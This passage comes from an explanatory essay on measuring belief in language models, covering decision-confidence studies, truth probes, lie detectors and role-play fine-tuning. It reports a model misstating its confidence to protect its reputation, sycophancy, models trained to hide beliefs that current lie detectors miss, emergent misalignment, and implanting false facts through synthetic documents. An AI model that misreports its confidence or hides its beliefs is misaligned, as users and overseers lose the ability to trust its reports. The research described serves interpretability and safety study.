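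The experiment covered GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and problem failed the first condition, mostly by small margins. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. On the second condition, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, clearly failed.

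A model could fail the first condition without hiding anything. Suppose it is 15% confident that one patient is ill and 25% confident about another, but writes 20% for both. If it then diagnoses only the second, its decisions will carry information missing from the stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder would treat the same discrepancy as noise around z. When they used all 16 outputs to infer z, decisions by capable models added very little information about the outcome.

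Passing such a test does not prove sincerity either, because, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. Models can have a reason to misreport. *The Confidence Game* (2026) describes a simplified game in which an agent weighs the fee for a task against its reputation with the user. In one setting, a language model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks where its true confidence was low.

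### Betting against one's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They recorded each model's probability, then showed the model the market's probability in a separate prompt and asked it to bet.

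A model should bet on Yes if its probability, p, is higher than the market's, m, and on No if it is lower. Under one of the two goals the researchers set, a model betting on Yes should stake (p − m) / (1 − m) of its money. With p at 55.4% and m at 45.4%, that is 0.1 / 0.546, or about 18%. Most of the models could do this sort of calculation when the bet was on a fair coin.

On real questions, no model bet in the direction of its stated probability more than 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip, and GPT models went against it more often than not. Most models' bets were further from the ideal for the goal they were given than if they had bet nothing. Yet each model's bets agreed with each other fairly well, and the correlation between their directions was still around 85% to 90% when the researchers changed the goal. Something stable seems to have guided the bets, but the stated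 probabilities didn't capture it.

The prompts may explain part of the mismatch. In one version of the test, a model had to give its forecast as a single letter, T or F, and the researchers took the probability of that letter as its confidence. In the betting prompt, the researchers let the same model reason at length and told it to form its own estimate first. That new estimate could easily fall on the other side of the market price. Seeing the price is a less convincing explanation, because a forecaster who learns that the market disagrees might move towards it and bet less, but wouldn't bet the other way for that reason alone.

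In a second experiment, the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models kept them. A score of +1 means that a model always kept answers more often when it was more confident in them, and −1 means the reverse. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers measured its confidence by the probability of a single token, and +0.64 when they asked it each question 100 times and counted how often it gave the same answer. At most one of these measures can be a good guide to the belief behind the model's behaviour. Pal and colleagues suspect that poor measurement and erratic behaviour both contribute to the mismatches.

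### Why the studies disagree

The three studies have no model in common, and they also differ in what they asked and in what they counted as a failure.

| | Smolin and Wilder | Yamin and colleagues | Pal and colleagues (bets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models include | GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5, Gemma 3 4B | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Does the decision prompt add information? | No | No | Yes, the market's probability |
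| May a model be more cautious than the odds require? | Yes, in the main test | Yes | No |
| A model does badly if | one number can't predict its other outputs | its decisions reveal something about the outcome that its stated probability omits | it bets against its stated probability |

Part of the disagreement is about what to call the same behaviour. Suppose a model gives an event a 25% chance but refuses any bet unless it is at least 35% confident. It would turn down a bet worth taking at any probability above 20%. Pal and colleagues would record a mismatch between its belief and its bet. Smolin and Wilder would estimate its threshold at 35% and predict the refusal correctly, and Yamin and colleagues would allow that it dislikes risk. But allowing for caution can't be the main reason the strong models did well in Smolin and Wilder's study, since they also did well when the thresholds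 came from the prompts instead of being estimated.

Differences between the models probably matter more. The weaker models in the latent-variable study showed milder versions of the problems Pal and colleagues found, including odd betting behaviour, and these problems shrank as capability rose. This is only a trend across nine models, though, and some recent results suggest that capability isn't enough. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 frontier models to predict unpredictable market movements. They committed to a prediction 6.5% of the time at first, rising to 54.0% as he showed them more professional-looking evidence. In one comparison, a display of invented numbers raised commitment from 24.5% to 36.8%, almost as much as real market data did. He attributes this to how the models decide whether to act, not to what they know.

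*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) similarly found that models' stated confidence was informative, but that the models kept answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer was high enough that they should have declined. In the choice equation, such a model could have a good z but a threshold that barely changes with the stakes.

The setting in which a model is questioned also matters. The prompts in the latent-variable study gave a model the whole case and asked for one answer. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) studies models partway through a chess-like game with hidden information. Asking about a position in isolation overstated performance in actual play by 28.4 percentage points for one player and 41.2 for another. So a probability that predicts a model's one-off decisions about kidney patients may be a poor guide to how it acts twenty moves into a game.

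A model's stated confidence can also agree with its decisions without tracking how likely its answers are to be right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer a question, state their confidence, and then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their stated confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. For these models, "90% confident" may have meant something more like "I'm going to go with this". This is less of a problem for Smolin and Wilder's prompts, which ask how likely a patient is to be ill, not how likely the model's own answer is to be right.

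### One case, several lines of reasoning

In the main part of the latent-variable study, each of the 16 outputs came from a separate conversation with its own reasoning. Agreement among them is therefore evidence more about the weights, which all those conversations share, than about any one instance. But reasoning involves random sampling, so two instances that read the same profile may reach different views of it.

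Smolin and Wilder tested this by branching. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about how likely the event was in 30 cases from each domain, without asking for a number. They collected five passages of reasoning for every case, then continued each passage five times, now asking for a probability. This gave 750 answers per model in each domain.

If the reasoning made no difference, answers that followed the same passage would be no closer together than answers that followed different ones. The intraclass correlation measures how much closer they are:

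ICC = variance between passages / total variance within the case

In an invented example, answers after one passage are 10% and 30%, and answers after another are 30% and 50%. The passage averages are 20% and 40%, so the variance between passages is 100 (in squared percentage points). The variance of all four answers is 200, so the ICC is 0.5. The real ICCs were also typically around 0.5, so the shared reasoning accounted for about half the variance in a model's stated probabilities for a given case, and the other half arose after the passage ended. These figures leave out differences between cases. They also don't show how widely the answers varied, and half the variance would matter little if all the answers fell between 18% and 22%.

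The researchers then checked whether the reasoning also affected decisions. They collected 20 passages per case and obtained all 16 outputs after each one. As before, they predicted decisions from stated probabilities and stated probabilities from decisions. Evidence from a different passage about the same case still predicted a model's outputs fairly well, as we would expect if instances inherit similar beliefs from the weights. Evidence from the same passage usually predicted them better, and sometimes much better.

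### The case and the written reasoning as rival explanations

A sceptic could explain most of the agreement in the latent-variable study without supposing that the model has any single state. A model might have one mechanism for writing probabilities and an unrelated one for recommending tests, each learned from different medical pages. Given an elderly patient with diabetes and high blood pressure, the first would produce a high probability and the second would recommend screening. Over 500 patients the two outputs would be correlated, and researchers could find a z that predicted both because it measured how ill the patients looked.

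One test would be to predict one model's decisions from another model's stated probabilities, much as Binder and colleagues did when they tested introspection. If GLM-5's probabilities predicted GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions as well as Terra's own probabilities did, the details of the case would explain most of the link between Terra's probabilities and its decisions. Any advantage for Terra's own probabilities would be evidence of something particular to Terra.

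The branching test partly answers the sceptic because it keeps the case the same. Evidence from the same passage predicts better than evidence from a different passage about the same patient, and the patient's profile can't explain that difference. So the case doesn't account for all of the predictive success, at least for the two models in that test, though it may still account for much of it in the main study. Even if the sceptic is right about why a strong model's stated probabilities agree with its decisions, a hospital can still rely on those probabilities to predict which patients the model will recommend for screening. Interpretationists would add that a sensible believer's opinions ought to follow the case closely.

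But the half of the variance that the passages explain in the branching test could come entirely from the propositions in them. Suppose the model is judging Jamie, a player in a game of Werewolf. In one passage of reasoning it notes that Jamie has dodged every question, and in another that nobody has given any real evidence yet. The first passage leads to higher probabilities and more votes against Jamie. The remark about dodging questions is a proposition in the context window and, like the one-sided case for ibuprofen, it might sway any reader.

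The design can't rule this out, because the researchers fed the exact text of each passage back to the model before every question. Anything that carried over from the reasoning to the answers therefore had to be something the model's weights could compute from that text. Giving the passages to a second model would help. If its answers diverged between passages just as much, the content of the reasoning would be enough to explain the effect. If they diverged less, the first model would be getting something from its own reasoning that other models don't. Beckmann and Butlin's "ghost in the machine" experiment took the opposite approach and altered a model's stored results while keeping the text the same.

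Even if the written propositions explain the whole effect, the instance is still a better basis for prediction than the weights alone, because two instances of one model can disagree about Jamie after reading the same game. To predict a vote, it is better to ask for the probability in the conversation where the model did its reasoning, since it may reach a different answer in a new one.

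## Reading belief from a model's internal activity

Smolin and Wilder's experiments couldn't show whether a model's reasoning affected its later answers other than through the written words. To look beyond the words, researchers can examine the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and revises that list in a series of stages called layers. If a model registers that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, its activations for a sentence saying so should differ in some regular way from its activations for a false sentence, and a probe looks for that difference.

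### How researchers train a probe

Researchers start with statements whose truth they can settle, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", and label each one true or false. They run the model on every statement and record the activation at one layer. They usually take it from the end of the sentence, because a model reads from left to right and earlier activations can't reflect words that come later. Then they fit a formula that turns the activation into a number between 0 and 1:

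p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in w by the corresponding number in h and adding the results. The researchers adjust w and b, but not the language model, until true statements get values near 1 and false ones get values near 0. They then test the probe on statements they didn't use for fitting.

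Suppose an activation contains two numbers instead of the usual thousands, and fitting the probe gives w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A statement with the activation (1.5, 1) gets σ(2), or about 0.88. One with (0.5, 2) gets σ(−1), or about 0.27. The vector w defines a direction, and the probe measures how far along it each activation lies. If true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other, researchers call w a truth direction.

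The 0.88 is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is labelled "true". Fitting corrects the probe's estimates but doesn't change the model, so the 0.88 isn't the model's credence. Researchers often measure a probe's performance by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that always ranks false statements above true ones gets 0.

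In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on Facebook's OPT 6.7B with 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Their probes were small neural networks, more flexible than the formula above. They trained each one on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to check that it hadn't just learned something specific to the training topics. The probes did fairly well on the new topics.

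### Replacing labels with logic

Collin Burns and colleagues had published a method in 2022 that needs no labels. It pairs each statement with its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The probe gives the statement a score p⁺ and the negation a score p⁻, and training makes the following loss as small as possible:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second is small when at least one score is close to zero. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With scores of 0.5 and 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The formula therefore penalises indecision more than slight incoherence.

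This also means the scores can't be credences. If a model were 60% confident in a claim, a probe that output 0.6 and 0.4 would have a loss of 0.16 and could lower that loss to 0.0001 by outputting 0.99 and 0.01 instead.

Burns and colleagues' probes were often more than 80% accurate, and they were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could represent a statement as true internally and still write that it was false. But the probes were only 62.1% accurate on GPT-J, the only model tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

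### The trouble with "not"

Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who later proposed the four criteria for belief, tested both methods on LLaMA 30B. Their version of Azaria and Mitchell's probe did well on the original topics. But when they negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of their six probes did worse than chance on the negated versions.

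New probes trained on all the original topics, including the plain version of every test sentence, and on 550 negated statements about companies. They still did poorly on negated scientific facts. Whatever the probes had detected correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

The method without labels failed differently. Its simple probes reached a near-perfect loss of 0.002 to 0.004 but were only 53% to 56% accurate. More flexible probes showed how this could happen, because at two of the three layers tested they had learned to tell which sentence in each pair contained the negation. A probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it has a loss of exactly zero but is right only half the time. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the activations to hide this difference, but the rescaling didn't work here.

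Better rescaling might help, as Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge. Their more general objection is that properties other than truth can satisfy the same formula. Let x be a statement and C the claim that x is commonly believed. Then:

Pr(x and C) + Pr(not x or not C) = 1

A probe could score each statement by the probability that it is both true and commonly believed, and score the statement's negation by 1 minus that probability. The two scores would always add up to 1, but the probe would not be tracking truth alone. Even requiring the scores to obey every law of probability would not single out truth.

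### What else a probe might track

Labels don't solve this problem, because people can label only the statements they are sure about. Among those statements, truth tends to correlate with several other properties. The sentences below are invented to separate them.

| Sentence and setting | True? | Widely believed? | Likely to be written? | Fits the context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France", in a travel guide | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
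| "Humans use only 10% of their brains", in a self-help book | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris is not in Peru", in a travel guide | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Prayer thins the blood better than any pill", from a faith healer in a novel | No | No | No | Yes |

A probe trained on sentences like the first could be tracking any of the four properties. Representing all of them would help a language model predict text, because what people write depends on what they believe, how they usually phrase things and who is speaking.

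Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a similar problem for very capable AI in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagined an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. Researchers train a "reporter" to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can grade its answers only when they know the truth themselves. One possible reporter translates what the system knows. Another, the human simulator, reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Both give correct answers to the questions used in training. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

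If a model already represents what people would think of a statement, a probe of the kind described above could find that representation, even though the probe is far too simple to simulate a person itself. Suppose a model had learned from thousands of case reports that a drug doctors consider harmless is dangerous with warfarin. A probe that tracked medical opinion would classify the drug as safe, and more training on statements that doctors agree about wouldn't correct the error. The probe would therefore fail on the questions where reading the model's internal state could teach us something new.

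### How well newer probes generalise

Researchers have since found probes that work better on negated sentences. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that large enough models represent truth and falsity along a clear straight line, and that this direction carries over between sets of statements. The paper also reports that Bürger and colleagues found two directions, a general truth direction and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated.

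A probe could misclassify sentences if a model's activations contain two directions related to truth. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks truth in every sentence, while the second tracks it in plain sentences but reverses in negated ones. A probe trained only on plain sentences could rely on the second number and then mislabel negated sentences.

| Statement | Activation | Score with w = (1, 2) | Score with w = (1, 0) |
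|---|---|---|---|
| True, plain | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, plain | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

A probe trained only on plain sentences could learn w = (1, 2), which separates the true ones from the false ones by a wide margin but misclassifies every negated sentence. Training on both kinds would tend to produce w = (1, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

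Real probes make this mistake at some layers and not others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, but those at the middle layers generalised well. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers near the end of the model, so their results may be a poor guide to what the middle layers contain.

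Evidence is mixed on whether probes trained on one subject or task work on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of several tasks in three small models. The probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, and the probes generally did badly on each other's tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives a more favourable result for Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on simple factual statements judged answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

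Two probes' directions can be nearly at right angles and still share a signal. Suppose a geography probe gives weight 1 to a shared truth signal and weight 3 to a signal specific to geography, and a medical probe does the same with a medical signal. The cosine of the angle between them is only 1/10. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes carried over well among five types of truth, but those trained on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, did not. Probes trained on lies in settings that reverse the usual expectation of honesty had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, so they more often ranked a false statement above a true one. Yet a probe trained on all the sets together did well on each of them, so a direction that works across them exists, though training on one set may not find it.

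In that study, sycophancy was also closer to the other types in base models, which have had only pre-training, than in chat models. Post-training seems to have separated sycophancy from the other types, so a probe trained to recognise ordinary falsehoods may miss it in the chat models that people use.

All these sets contain statements that researchers can label, so success on them doesn't rule out the human simulator. A better test uses models that believe something other than what they say. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 such models and checked their hidden beliefs against their chains of thought and their behaviour on other tasks. Two kinds of probe and a detector based on token probabilities had worked better on more capable models when a prompt led them to lie, but all three did much worse on the 13 trained models. A judge that read the chains of thought still had a balanced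 accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed up there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many probes also fail when a model adopts a persona that believes false claims.

### Finding information and showing that a model uses it

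A probe may find information about truth that has no effect on what the model writes, so a high score isn't enough to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, relates this distinction between information and use to theories of representation. Some theories hold that what a state represents depends on the information it carries, others that it depends on what the system does with the state, and many philosophers now appeal to both. Probes give evidence about the information a state carries, but researchers have to change the state and observe the effect to learn how the model uses it.

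The best-known example comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves without giving it the board. They could still use a probe on the network's activity to determine whether a black piece was on a particular square. When they altered the activity to correspond to a white piece, the network produced moves that suited a white piece there.

With a truth direction, the intervention adds a multiple of w to the activation:

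h′ = h + αw

The activation (0.5, 2) from earlier scored 0.27. Adding w = (2, −1) gives (2.5, 1), which scores 0.98. The score had to rise because the change follows the probe's own direction, so the important test is whether the model behaves differently. Friedman and Duede report that Marks and Tegmark could make models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's output. But if the test is whether the model then calls the statement true, a direction that only made the word "true" more likely would also pass. The packing list is a better test because it needn't contain that word. Friedman and Duede say that Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence on use still unclear.

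Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the activations that matter most to an output. In GPT-J, activations in a middle layer were important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After researchers edited that layer to produce "Rome", the model also generated advice to fly to Rome for people who wanted to see the tower. We would expect a belief about the tower's location to affect related outputs in this way. But as Chalmers notes, the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower", so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

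### Belief, goal or working assumption

Chalmers proposes propositional interpretability, a programme that explains an AI system through its attitudes to propositions. This requires identifying whole propositions as well as concepts, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also requires identifying the system's attitude to the proposition, because the system might believe it, want it to be true or suppose it for the sake of argument. The long-term aim is thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

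To use current truth probes, someone has to choose the proposition in advance and know which training examples are true, and the method doesn't obviously extend to goals. Feng and colleagues made some progress by training separate probes for names and for countries, and another that works out which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can recover "Greg lives in Italy" from a text about several people, but only for the kinds of fact the researchers built probes for.

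Chalmers also distinguishes stored beliefs from active judgements. In a neural network, he would expect the weights to encode stored beliefs and the activations to encode active judgements. A probe of the activations could therefore miss the ibuprofen warning, even if the model has stored it, because the model is writing about something else.

Friedman and Duede object that probes are too coarse to tell belief from acceptance, which means treating something as settled for practical purposes. For example, a radiographer may treat a patient as pregnant until a test shows otherwise, while thinking pregnancy very unlikely. Both attitudes guide action, are fairly coherent and apply across many subjects, so an internal state with these features could be either. Philosophers tell them apart by noting that beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on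 what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that we need to observe a system's behaviour in many situations to know which attitude a probe has found.

A defender of probes could take readings in those same situations. Suppose a model reads the warning once in a pub quiz and once in a question from a patient. If the probe's score is higher for the patient's question, although neither prompt contains new evidence about the drugs, the probe may be measuring caution. If the score stays level and drops only when someone produces a large trial that found no extra bleeding, it is more plausible that the probe is measuring belief. This experiment is reasonable, but it concedes most of Friedman and Duede's point, because it relies on changes in context to separate the attitudes. They claim only that probing can't be the largest part of the explanation.

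### Words a model is ready to write

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a way of reading activations without choosing a proposition or labelling any statements. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a small change in an activation would affect the words a model writes, immediately or later in the text. They average these effects over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Applying it to an activation gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

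scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here norm rescales the result, and W is the model's usual way of converting its final activations to token scores. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, whether or not it writes them this time.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", one of the words read from its internal activity was "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activation with the one for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions that required an unstated step like this, the same kind of replacement produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

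In a related experiment, the researchers averaged activations to find a direction for each unstated concept, much as one might build an ordinary probe. They then split each direction into two parts. The smaller part, made up of directions for words the model was ready to write, accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance. Replacing it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, while replacing the larger part did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers kept the larger part from affecting the smaller one. So most of what a probe reads can have little effect on the answer, even when the probe correctly identifies the concept.

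They found a similar gap with Spanish passages. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readout at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage contained another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence in it. The information in the readout therefore affected the answer in two tasks but apparently not in the other two.

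These readouts are also lists of words, not propositions. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, "spider", "legs" and "eight" don't show how the model connects the three. In the case of the man with the headache, a list of "ibuprofen", "warfarin" and "bleeding" would fit both the warning and a denial of it.

Another of their examples comes closer to a judgement. A user says that the pain is gone after taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous one. Before the model reached the request, the readout included "safe" for the smaller dose, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one. At the same point, the readout from a base version of the model included "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Both versions read the same sentences, so post-training had apparently added something like the assistant's assessment of the dose. Beckmann and Butlin found the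 persona active only while a model was writing, but here part of the persona's point of view seems to be present while the model reads the user's message.

A model may also use a fact that doesn't appear in the readout. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, these representations play no part in recalling simple facts, or in most of what a language model does. The model could therefore correctly answer a direct question about ibuprofen when the readout contains nothing relevant. The warning might appear in the readout only when the model has to combine it with other information, as when writing a packing list for a man on warfarin.

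### When a probe is evidence about a state

Suppose a probe trained on sentences about cities and animals gives the ibuprofen warning a score of 0.97. This shows that the model's activations place the warning with other true sentences, which is useful for checking many claims with little effort. But the score could depend entirely on the content of the sentence and what people generally think of it. It is evidence about a belief state if it changes with that state while the sentence stays the same.

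Researchers could use a model's own mistakes to check whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's beliefs. They could take false claims that the model asserts consistently, however the question is worded, and see how the probe scores them. If it scores them as false, it may be tracking the truth more closely than whatever guides the model's answers does. If it scores them as true, it may be following the model. The errors have to be peculiar to that model, because a probe for common opinion would also score popular errors, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, as true.

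The probe's direction must also affect what the model does, which researchers can test with the packing list. If shifting the model's representation of the warning towards "false" along that direction changes the list in many separate conversations, that is evidence of something in the weights. A score that falls in a single conversation, after the user pastes in a leaflet calling the combination harmless, is evidence about that instance. But the leaflet also changes which sentences fit the context, so the researchers would still need to check whether the model includes the ibuprofen in the list.

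## Role-play and trained-in false claims

Pasting a leaflet into a conversation gives the model new evidence about ibuprofen, so a change in its answers may be a sensible response to what it has read. To separate the proposition more cleanly from the state of the agent asserting it, researchers can choose a claim that everyone now agrees is false and change only who is speaking or how they train the model. For example, if a model starts to defend the claim that an invisible aether carries light waves, or to reason from it, the cause must lie in the model, its context window or the character it is presenting.

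### False claims that Darwin would have believed

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares false claims a character would have believed with false claims the character would have rejected. Charles Darwin, for example, would probably have agreed that the aether transmits light, but he would have rejected the equally false claim that barnacles are plants (an invented example). If playing Darwin only made a model worse at telling truth from falsehood, the model should become more likely to treat both kinds of claim as true. An increase for only the first kind would probably be due to the character.

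The study covered ten historical figures, among them Marie Curie and Machiavelli, and five typical characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each of these 15 personas, a language model wrote 120 claims of each kind on matching topics. The researchers then brought out the personas in four ways:

- A prompt told the model who it was, when it lived, how it talked and what it could know.
- In-context examples gave it up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, without naming the person.
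- Persona fine-tuning adjusted the weights using 300 answers that Claude had written in character.
- Character training began with a short description of the persona's voice and outlook. The researchers trained the model to prefer answers that fitted this description, and then trained it on accounts of itself written as the character.

For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice, about 6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

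The role-play itself succeeded. Llama answered questions about its name, birthplace and era in character 100% of the time when prompted and 98% after persona fine-tuning. With 32 in-context examples it averaged only 50%, because it nearly always identified some famous people and never identified some obscure ones.

### Three measurements

The researchers trained probes on simple true and false statements and converted each raw score, s, to a common scale:

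position = (s − F) / (T − F)

A claim's position is (score − F)/(T − F), where F is the average score of false statements and T is the average score of true ones, so an average falsehood is at 0 and an average truth at 1. Fine-tuning can change which direction in the activations corresponds to truth, so each fine-tuned model had its own probe. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that before training F is −2, T is 2, and the aether claim scores −1.2. Its position is 0.2. If after training F is −3, T is 3, and the claim scores −1.5, its position is 0.25, a shift of +0.05 towards the true end.

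In the challenge test, the researchers wrote a claim into the conversation as the model's previous reply. The user then answered, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model judged whether the model's next reply defended the claim. In the downstream test, the user instead asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. After the aether claim, for instance, a user might ask what carries sunlight across empty space.

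The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift towards the true end | Claims defended | Claims reasoned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.12 or +0.20, depending on the layer | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe shifts aren't strictly comparable. The character-training figures measure how much further the persona's beliefs moved than the matched falsehoods did. The higher figure is more reliable because it comes from a deeper layer. At the earlier layer, a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on the same kind of statement in chat format. The +0.28 covers only claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, whereas the misaligned model's other two scores cover 13 categories of claim. The first two rows of behavioural results do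 use the same claims, and the difference there is very large.

After persona fine-tuning, Llama sounded like Darwin but usually gave up Darwin's mistakes when challenged, often without dropping the character. Something that distinguishes truth from falsehood by modern standards was evidently still affecting what the characters did, much as Roberta's own knowledge affects how she plays the queen. The prompt described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so a faithful portrayal could also involve backing down when told that experts disagree. But modesty should have weakened true and false claims equally, and the same fine-tuned models defended 64.9% of the true claims that their personas would also have accepted.

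The personas had some effect too, since the models defended only 0.5% of the falsehoods that their personas would have rejected. Character training made this effect much stronger. After this training, Llama defended 62.3% of the persona's false beliefs and 13.5% of the matched falsehoods, and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

Emergent misalignment goes deeper than persona fine-tuning, and the amount of training doesn't explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues trained one version of Llama to play Ada Lovelace and another to be misaligned, using the same number of examples and the same settings. The Lovelace version defended 3.3% of Lovelace's false beliefs, while the misaligned version defended 45.8% of its false claims.

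### Prompts, examples and a smaller model

Prompts and in-context examples don't change the model's weights, and their effects on the probe were weaker and harder to interpret. The researchers subtracted the change in the probe's raw score for matched falsehoods from the change for claims the persona believed. At the deeper layer, the difference was +0.86 for prompts and +0.46 for 32 examples.

These positive numbers reflect a smaller fall in the score of the persona's beliefs, not a move towards the true end. At the earlier layer, a persona prompt lowered the score of the persona's beliefs by 0.91, of matched falsehoods by 1.88 and of simple truths by 2.38. The effect didn't depend entirely on the right persona. The difference at that layer was +0.88 with examples from the person's own life, +0.67 with examples from other people's lives and +0.33 with general encyclopaedia facts.

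The smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, showed the same order of effects with smaller probe shifts. Persona fine-tuning shifted the probe score for the persona's beliefs by +0.04, and the model defended 17.3% of them. The figures were +0.09 and 41.6% for character training, and +0.15 and 43% for emergent misalignment. In-context examples raised the persona's beliefs relative to the matched falsehoods for 13 of the 15 personas, but not for Machiavelli or the Victorian spiritualist. Only facts from the right person's life produced a positive difference on this model.

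Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of belief. This concern is serious here because a sentence about the aether fits a conversation with Darwin better than a sentence about barnacles being plants. They found that the direction separating these two kinds of falsehood was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probe isn't simply detecting what Darwin would have said. The probe could still be tracking likelihood more generally, but if it measured only how well a sentence fits its context, role-playing Darwin should have changed the aether claim's score a lot, and it hardly did. The concern is greater for emergent misalignment, since training on bad advice could make false and hateful sentences more likely without making the model believe them.

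### Implanting a single fact

Researchers can also try to make a model believe a false fact without giving it a character. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. They compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by Claude. The second edited the weights associated with the fact. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, such as articles and textbook passages, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

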